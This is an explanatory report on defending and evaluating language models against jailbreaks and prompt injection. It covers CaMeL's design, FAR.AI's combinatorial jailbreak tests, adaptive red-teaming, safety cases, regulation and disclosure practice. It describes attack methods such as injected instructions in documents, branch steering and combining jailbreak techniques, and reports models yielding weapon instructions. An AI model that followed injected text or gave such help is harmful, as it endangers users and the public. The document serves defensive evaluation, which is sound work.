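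Cheng and colleagues report that their defense cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2% while preserving 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless prompts. The 1.2% figure was measured on particular attacks and is not a certified limit.

### Why no distance captures "the same request"

For images, a small enough pixel change nearly always leaves the content intact, so a certificate against small changes is useful. For text, the number of changed words doesn't measure the change in meaning. Translating a harmful request can change every token but leave the meaning the same, while replacing one word can turn it into a harmless question. An attacker also doesn't need to hide the change, and Kumar and colleagues note that an adversarial suffix can be longer than the request it accompanies.

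Measuring distance in meaning would fit the problem better, but another model would have to judge it, and an attacker could try to fool that model too. Erase-and-check covers added text, and the token-based vote covers a few replaced tokens. Neither covers PAIR, which can rewrite the whole request, unless the filter or model recognizes the new wording by itself.

### CaMeL: guarantees by design

A system can also offer guarantees about what a model is able to do, without any about how it answers. *AutoDojo* (2026) distinguishes such system-level defenses against prompt injection from filters and from changes to the prompt. One of the best known is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describes how its parts work together:

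1. A "privileged" language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A "quarantined" model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text. It can extract values such as a date or an address but cannot use tools.
3. An interpreter, an ordinary program, carries out the plan. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
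4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against security policies written as code.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a budget to the address in some meeting notes. Hidden instructions in the notes to delete files have no effect, because the plan contains no such step. Replacing the address with hidden text is more dangerous, because the plan needs an address from the notes. A policy can still stop the email, because the labels show that the address came from an untrusted document and that its owner isn't allowed to read the budget.

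The guarantee therefore rules out tool calls that were not in the plan and data transfers that the policies forbid. It does not ensure that the extracted values are true, so an injection could still corrupt a summary or supply the wrong date for a meeting. If the plan branches on the contents of an email, the email's author can influence which branch runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls this branch steering and permits it.

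The same paper discusses two criticisms of the original interpreter, that its loop for retrying plans leaks information and that its labels can miss indirect influence. Suppose a variable starts as "not urgent" and changes only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the variable keeps its trusted label, although its value depends on the email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python features such as exceptions make it hard to prove strong claims about where information flows.

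*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo, with "comparable task performance". Nasr and colleagues did not attack this kind of design.

The assistant loses the most usefulness when it has to learn what to do from the untrusted text itself. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies such tasks as a basic limitation of separating planning from reading. A user who asks the assistant to "do whatever this email asks" wants the email to control the assistant's actions, which the design prevents. Policies also reduce usefulness. A policy that rejects every address found in a document would block the legitimate version of the budget task, so someone has to decide which cases to allow.

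CaMeL protects a user from third parties and treats the user's request as fully trusted. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so the privileged model would receive the harmful request as a legitimate instruction. CaMeL's labels record where information came from and who may see it, but not whether it is dangerous. A request for weapon instructions may need no tools, and showing the answer to the person who asked for it would not break any rule based on those labels.

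## How to test and state a safety claim about a deployed model

No existing certificate covers an attacker who can reword a harmful request, so a company that says its model resists jailbreaks has to rely on tests. Failed attacks are useful evidence only if readers know who the attackers were, how hard they tried and which system they attacked.

### The parts of a safety claim

A claim about a deployed language model needs more detail than a threat model for an image classifier, because the company can change the system at any time and results depend on how long the testers kept trying. The table replaces the vague claim "GPT-5.6 Sol is robust to jailbreaks" with one that FAR.AI's July 2026 test supports.

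| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | Detailed help with at least 75% of test requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive or cyber attacks, counted separately for each area |
| Attacker | Someone who combines known jailbreak techniques without adapting them to the model's replies |
| Access and budget | An ordinary paid developer account and 1,500 prepared attacks |
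| Configuration | The model as a chatbot, with OpenAI's safeguards on, in mid-July 2026 |
| What the testers tried | 1,000 random and 500 expert-chosen combinations of 67 techniques, none of which worked |
| Who tried | FAR.AI, an outside research group |
| Expiry | When OpenAI changes the model or its safeguards, or a stronger technique becomes public |

FAR.AI set no expiry, so the one in the last row is a suggestion. Within a week of the results, AI Frontiers reported that someone had used a universal jailbreak to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. That refutes "robust to jailbreaks" but not the longer claim, which covers only the kind of attacks FAR.AI ran.

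The configuration matters because companies sell the same model with different safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, recommends a separate assessment for each major configuration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's protections, so testing the model alone would miss some of them.

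Even small technical choices can change a result. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG's success rate against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 ranged from 71% to 85% across several reasonable setups, and fell to 47% without the system prompt. Small test sets add uncertainty. If an attack works on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 42% to 58%.

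A safety claim also has to give the number of attempts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra and chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4%. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

### How FAR.AI tested four models

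Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built the attacks in *AI Security Leaderboard* from 67 techniques, which they call primitives. They are 23 ways of presenting a harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona for the model, 17 transformations such as encoding the text, and 6 follow-up messages. Most came from papers, code repositories and online forums. FAR.AI rewrote them because companies often block the exact wording of a jailbreak once it has spread. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations.

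The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas. Half were technical requests that would be harmful whatever the stated purpose, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half stated a harmful aim openly. The test then ran as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over the 23 ways of presenting a request. Have one experienced tester choose 500 more.
2. Try each combination on eight requests per area. Keep it for a given model and area if it works on at least four.
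3. Try the survivors on 24 new requests in that area, and keep those that work on at least half.
4. Run the rest on all 72 requests. Count a combination as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of them.

The early rounds save money and rarely screen out an effective jailbreak. A jailbreak that works on exactly 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first round.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
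|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $58 and $278 figures are FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. They apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

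Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first confirmed jailbreak, correcting for near-duplicates. By this measure, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the area. The models rank the same as they do by the simple average, but the areas rank differently. Cyberattacks are Grok's cheapest area by the simple average, at $24, but its most expensive by the second measure, at $206. This ranking excludes biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak.

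*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, states this result less carefully than the full report does. It describes the $58 attack on Grok as drawing out harmful information "across every domain we tested", but in the full report $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area.

The count of universal jailbreaks is probably too low. FAR.AI's automatic judges missed about 24% of the replies that people counted as successful jailbreaks. If the judges missed that share of every attack's successes, a jailbreak would have to work about 98% of the time to score 75%.

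FAR.AI promised an update with each major model release, but in November 2026 its announcement still gave the July results. Gray Swan's tracker covers newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index, which combines tests of harmless and harmful requests with a test of common jailbreak techniques. Neither the tracker nor the index gives a cost per universal jailbreak, so their scores can't extend FAR.AI's table.

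### What a thousand failures prove

Suppose a share p of all random combinations are universal jailbreaks for some model. The chance that 1,000 random draws include none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If more than about 0.3% of combinations worked, a test of 1,000 would have had a better than 95% chance of finding at least one. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 3/n after n tries without a success. At a rate below 0.3%, an attacker who draws combinations at random needs more than 330 tries per success on average. FAR.AI multiplies a number of this kind by the cost of testing each combination to get its lower bound of about $14,000.

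The bound is weaker than it sounds. In a pool of 100 million combinations, a rate of 0.3% would still leave about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The bound also applies to the average cost, and at that rate about one attacker in four would succeed within the first 100 tries. Timm and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that an attacker "will have to spend" at least this much.

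The dollar figure is also rough. The formula depends on each model's price per query, yet the report gives the same bound of $14,200 for all twelve combinations of model and area in which it found no jailbreak. That looks more like a common cap than a separate estimate for each model.

Above all, the bound applies only to attackers who choose combinations the way the test did. On Gemini, 1.8% of random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of those the experienced tester chose. The same tester's 500 choices all failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is further evidence that these models resist known techniques. By the rule of three, fewer than about 0.6% of similar choices by that tester would work, though a different expert might do better.

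### Why AISI can break models that passed

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target. Its tester chose all 500 combinations without tailoring them to any one model. An attacker who can learn from each reply has a much easier search. A random guess at a four-digit lock has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, an attacker needs at most 40 tries.

AISI's testers work in this adaptive way for hours or longer, and they have found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they examined. Davies and his colleagues at AISI developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, one of the methods that FAR.AI excluded. Timm and colleagues left adaptive methods out because running a new search for every model and request would have cost too much, but they acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed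 attacks stop making progress.

The two results are compatible because AISI's tests measure how much work a skilled attacker needs once a company has blocked the known techniques. But these tests are harder to repeat across many models because they depend so much on the people involved.

FAR.AI also tested the models only as chatbots. Its results don't cover an agent that reads web pages and uses tools, where an attacker has other ways in.

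### From a minimum floor to a safety case

Several groups have proposed ways to judge from test results whether a model is safe enough to release. FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard with its leaderboard. MLCommons, an industry consortium, introduced a jailbreak benchmark in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* gives developers a step-by-step plan and a template. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through a complete argument for one imaginary deployment.

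| Proposal | What a developer would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | The model withstands known and easily found attacks | It leaves out adaptive attacks |
| MLCommons' benchmark | How far a safety score falls under a standard set of attacks | It covers only single messages in English |
| GovAI's common standard | Comparable results for each type of biological risk and each configuration | Developers have not agreed on benchmarks or required levels |
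| AISI's principles | Evidence that the safeguards meet stated requirements, with a plan for retesting | The developer judges whether the evidence is enough |
| Safety case | Test results, and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | It relies on uncertain estimates of real-world harm |

Under the Minimal Standard, developers should prevent any known or easily found combination of the attack techniques it covers from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard assumes only defenses that several companies already use. A failure is much more informative than a pass, because it means that a competitor has blocked attacks that this developer has not. FAR.AI suggests that governments make the standard a condition of public contracts and use it to decide which models need closer testing.

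A public floor also gives developers a target to train against, as R2D2's developers did with GCG. FAR.AI shared its unredacted report with the companies before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses. Later editions will need new versions of the attacks, or they may measure only whether the companies blocked the old ones.

MLCommons scores each system with and without jailbreaks and calls the difference the Resilience Gap. Across 39 text models in version 0.5, the average safety score fell by 19.8 percentage points, and 35 models received a lower grade under attack. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean a safer model. A model whose score falls from 60% to 55% has a smaller gap than one whose score falls from 95% to 80%, but the second is much safer under attack.

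MLCommons warned that the judge's error rates were too high for high-stakes decisions. It also withheld the models' names, so buyers can't use the results to choose between them. It planned a full version for early 2026, but in February MLCommons (2026) released a classification of attacks, which it said was not a benchmark. The classification sorts attacks by how they work, so that different testers can check whether they have tested the same kinds of attack.

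GovAI's report proposes requiring developers to give results for each category of biological risk and the share of harmless requests their safeguards block. It also proposes stricter requirements as models become more useful for biological misuse. It sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine model tests with access controls and monitoring, which most current evaluations leave out.

The strongest form of safety claim is a safety case, which Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe". The developer can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model has that ability, the developer has to show that its safeguards hold up against a red team, a group of people who attack the system to test it. DeepMind gives its red team extra advantages because real attackers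 may put in much more effort than the red team does.

The example safety case spells out what has to be true of the red team:

- Its members are on average more skilled than the novices the safeguards are meant to stop.
- They know at least as much about the safeguards as those novices would, and have at least the same resources.
- The developer pays them well for success, including for avoiding account bans as well as refusals.
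- Experts adjust the results for illegal methods that the red team cannot use.

The argument then uses an "uplift model" to estimate how much harm could still occur despite the safeguards. In an invented example, 100 people a year attempt some attack, and help from an unprotected model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. That help adds 0.9 successful attacks a year. If red-team results suggest that the safeguards stop nine people in ten from getting it, the figure falls to 0.09, or about one additional attack every 11 years.

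The red team can inform only the last step. The number of attackers and their chances of success come from expert judgment, and if the number of attackers is ten times too low, so is the estimate of harm. DeepMind says red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but acknowledges that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Still, a safety case puts in writing the guesses that readers of a bare jailbreak score would make without noticing, so others can dispute them.

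### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code names four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

Developers who sign the code's safety chapter agree to build safeguards that can withstand pressure such as jailbreaks and malicious fine-tuning. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The code sets no minimum number of attempts, maximum attack success rate or minimum time to a jailbreak. Each developer defines its own level of unacceptable risk.

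Other rules also depend on documents that companies write themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies have published safety frameworks, which describe the tests and protections they intend to use as their models become more capable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that new laws increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it but does not prescribe a particular jailbreak test, so it can hold a company to a weak promise as well as a strict one.

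The US government has no public standard for adversarial testing. Lawfare wrote in October 2026 that an executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating such models in August but decided not to publish it.

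The government has acted without a stated test. AI Frontiers reports that an alleged cyber jailbreak, limited to a narrow set of tasks, led officials to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes officials as improvising and passing on their concerns informally. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether another model with the same weakness would be treated the same way.

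### Reporting a jailbreak

A claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak is only as reliable as the system for reporting one. In August 2026, AI Frontiers found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for outsiders to report jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, researchers first had to be accepted into a reward program and sign a confidentiality agreement. Without Anthropic's consent, researchers could not disclose even jailbreaks that the company had already fixed. OpenAI's agreement covered all prompts, replies and findings.

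Other companies offered less. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, who wrote the AI Frontiers article with Adam Gleave, sent Grok's developer a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Some secrecy is necessary, because a jailbreak published before the company fixes it could help attackers. But permanent secrecy hides failures from governments, users and other developers whose models may have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a temporary embargo, after which researchers could describe their work in general terms. An independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company and publish how long each fix took. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988, and in July 2026 a group of universities released a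 tool that sends it reports about AI systems.

Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is closer to this approach. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing. But the program pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity.

Companies and researchers also need a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 based on four questions:

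- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of task does it work on?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find it?

If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the jailbreak scores 0 overall. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every standard scanner detects Log4Shell, so a severity rating also needs a date.

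The draft covers only cybersecurity. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system based on similar factors, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

### Retesting after a break

After a company blocks a jailbreak, repeating the original prompt tests only whether that exact wording still works. FAR.AI expects the underlying technique to keep working in a new form, so testers should also try new versions of it and have an adaptive attacker try to break the repaired system.

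Testers should also repeat the rest of the test. FAR.AI's expert-chosen attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the number stayed about the same or rose. A retest limited to biology would have made the new model look much safer than it was. Testers also need to check harmless requests, because a hasty fix may make the model refuse more of them.

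The example safety case allows developers to use the red team's attacks to fix specific weaknesses, but not as general training data, so the red team's later results remain a better guide to attacks the developers haven't seen.

A company also needs time to respond. The example safety case has to show that, even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, the risk would stay within an acceptable limit for at least the next month. The company therefore needs monitoring good enough to notice the failure and a response plan, such as restricting access while engineers build a fix. GovAI similarly asks developers to report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge.

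### When developers grade themselves

A developer that certifies its own model can choose the requests, the testers, the time limit and the definition of success, and it has a commercial reason to report that no serious attack succeeded. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies dispute the severity of outside findings and decide for themselves when to fix them, often using criteria outsiders can't see. Under Anthropic's draft scale, a company may raise the calculated score but not lower it. This rule limits one kind of bias, but a company that scores its own jailbreaks can still give low answers to the four questions.

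DeepMind recommends separating the people who attack safeguards from those who build them, partly so that the two groups don't share blind spots. An internal team can provide some of that separation, but its members still work for the company that wants to release the model.

Outside evaluators have more freedom if they control access and publication. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks for two versions of a model. One is as close as possible to what users will get, and the other has no safeguards, so that SecureBio can find out what an attacker could do after breaking them. It has published results independently of developers and plans to do so again when it considers this useful.

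Independence is a matter of degree, though. FAR.AI tests models before release for many leading developers, which gives it experience but also a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also gains attention when its public tests find dramatic failures. Readers can allow for such interests if evaluators disclose who paid, who chose the tests and who could block publication.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, would have government agencies, rather than companies, set hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. Developers would have less control over how their own models are evaluated, but the examiners would still need adaptive tests.
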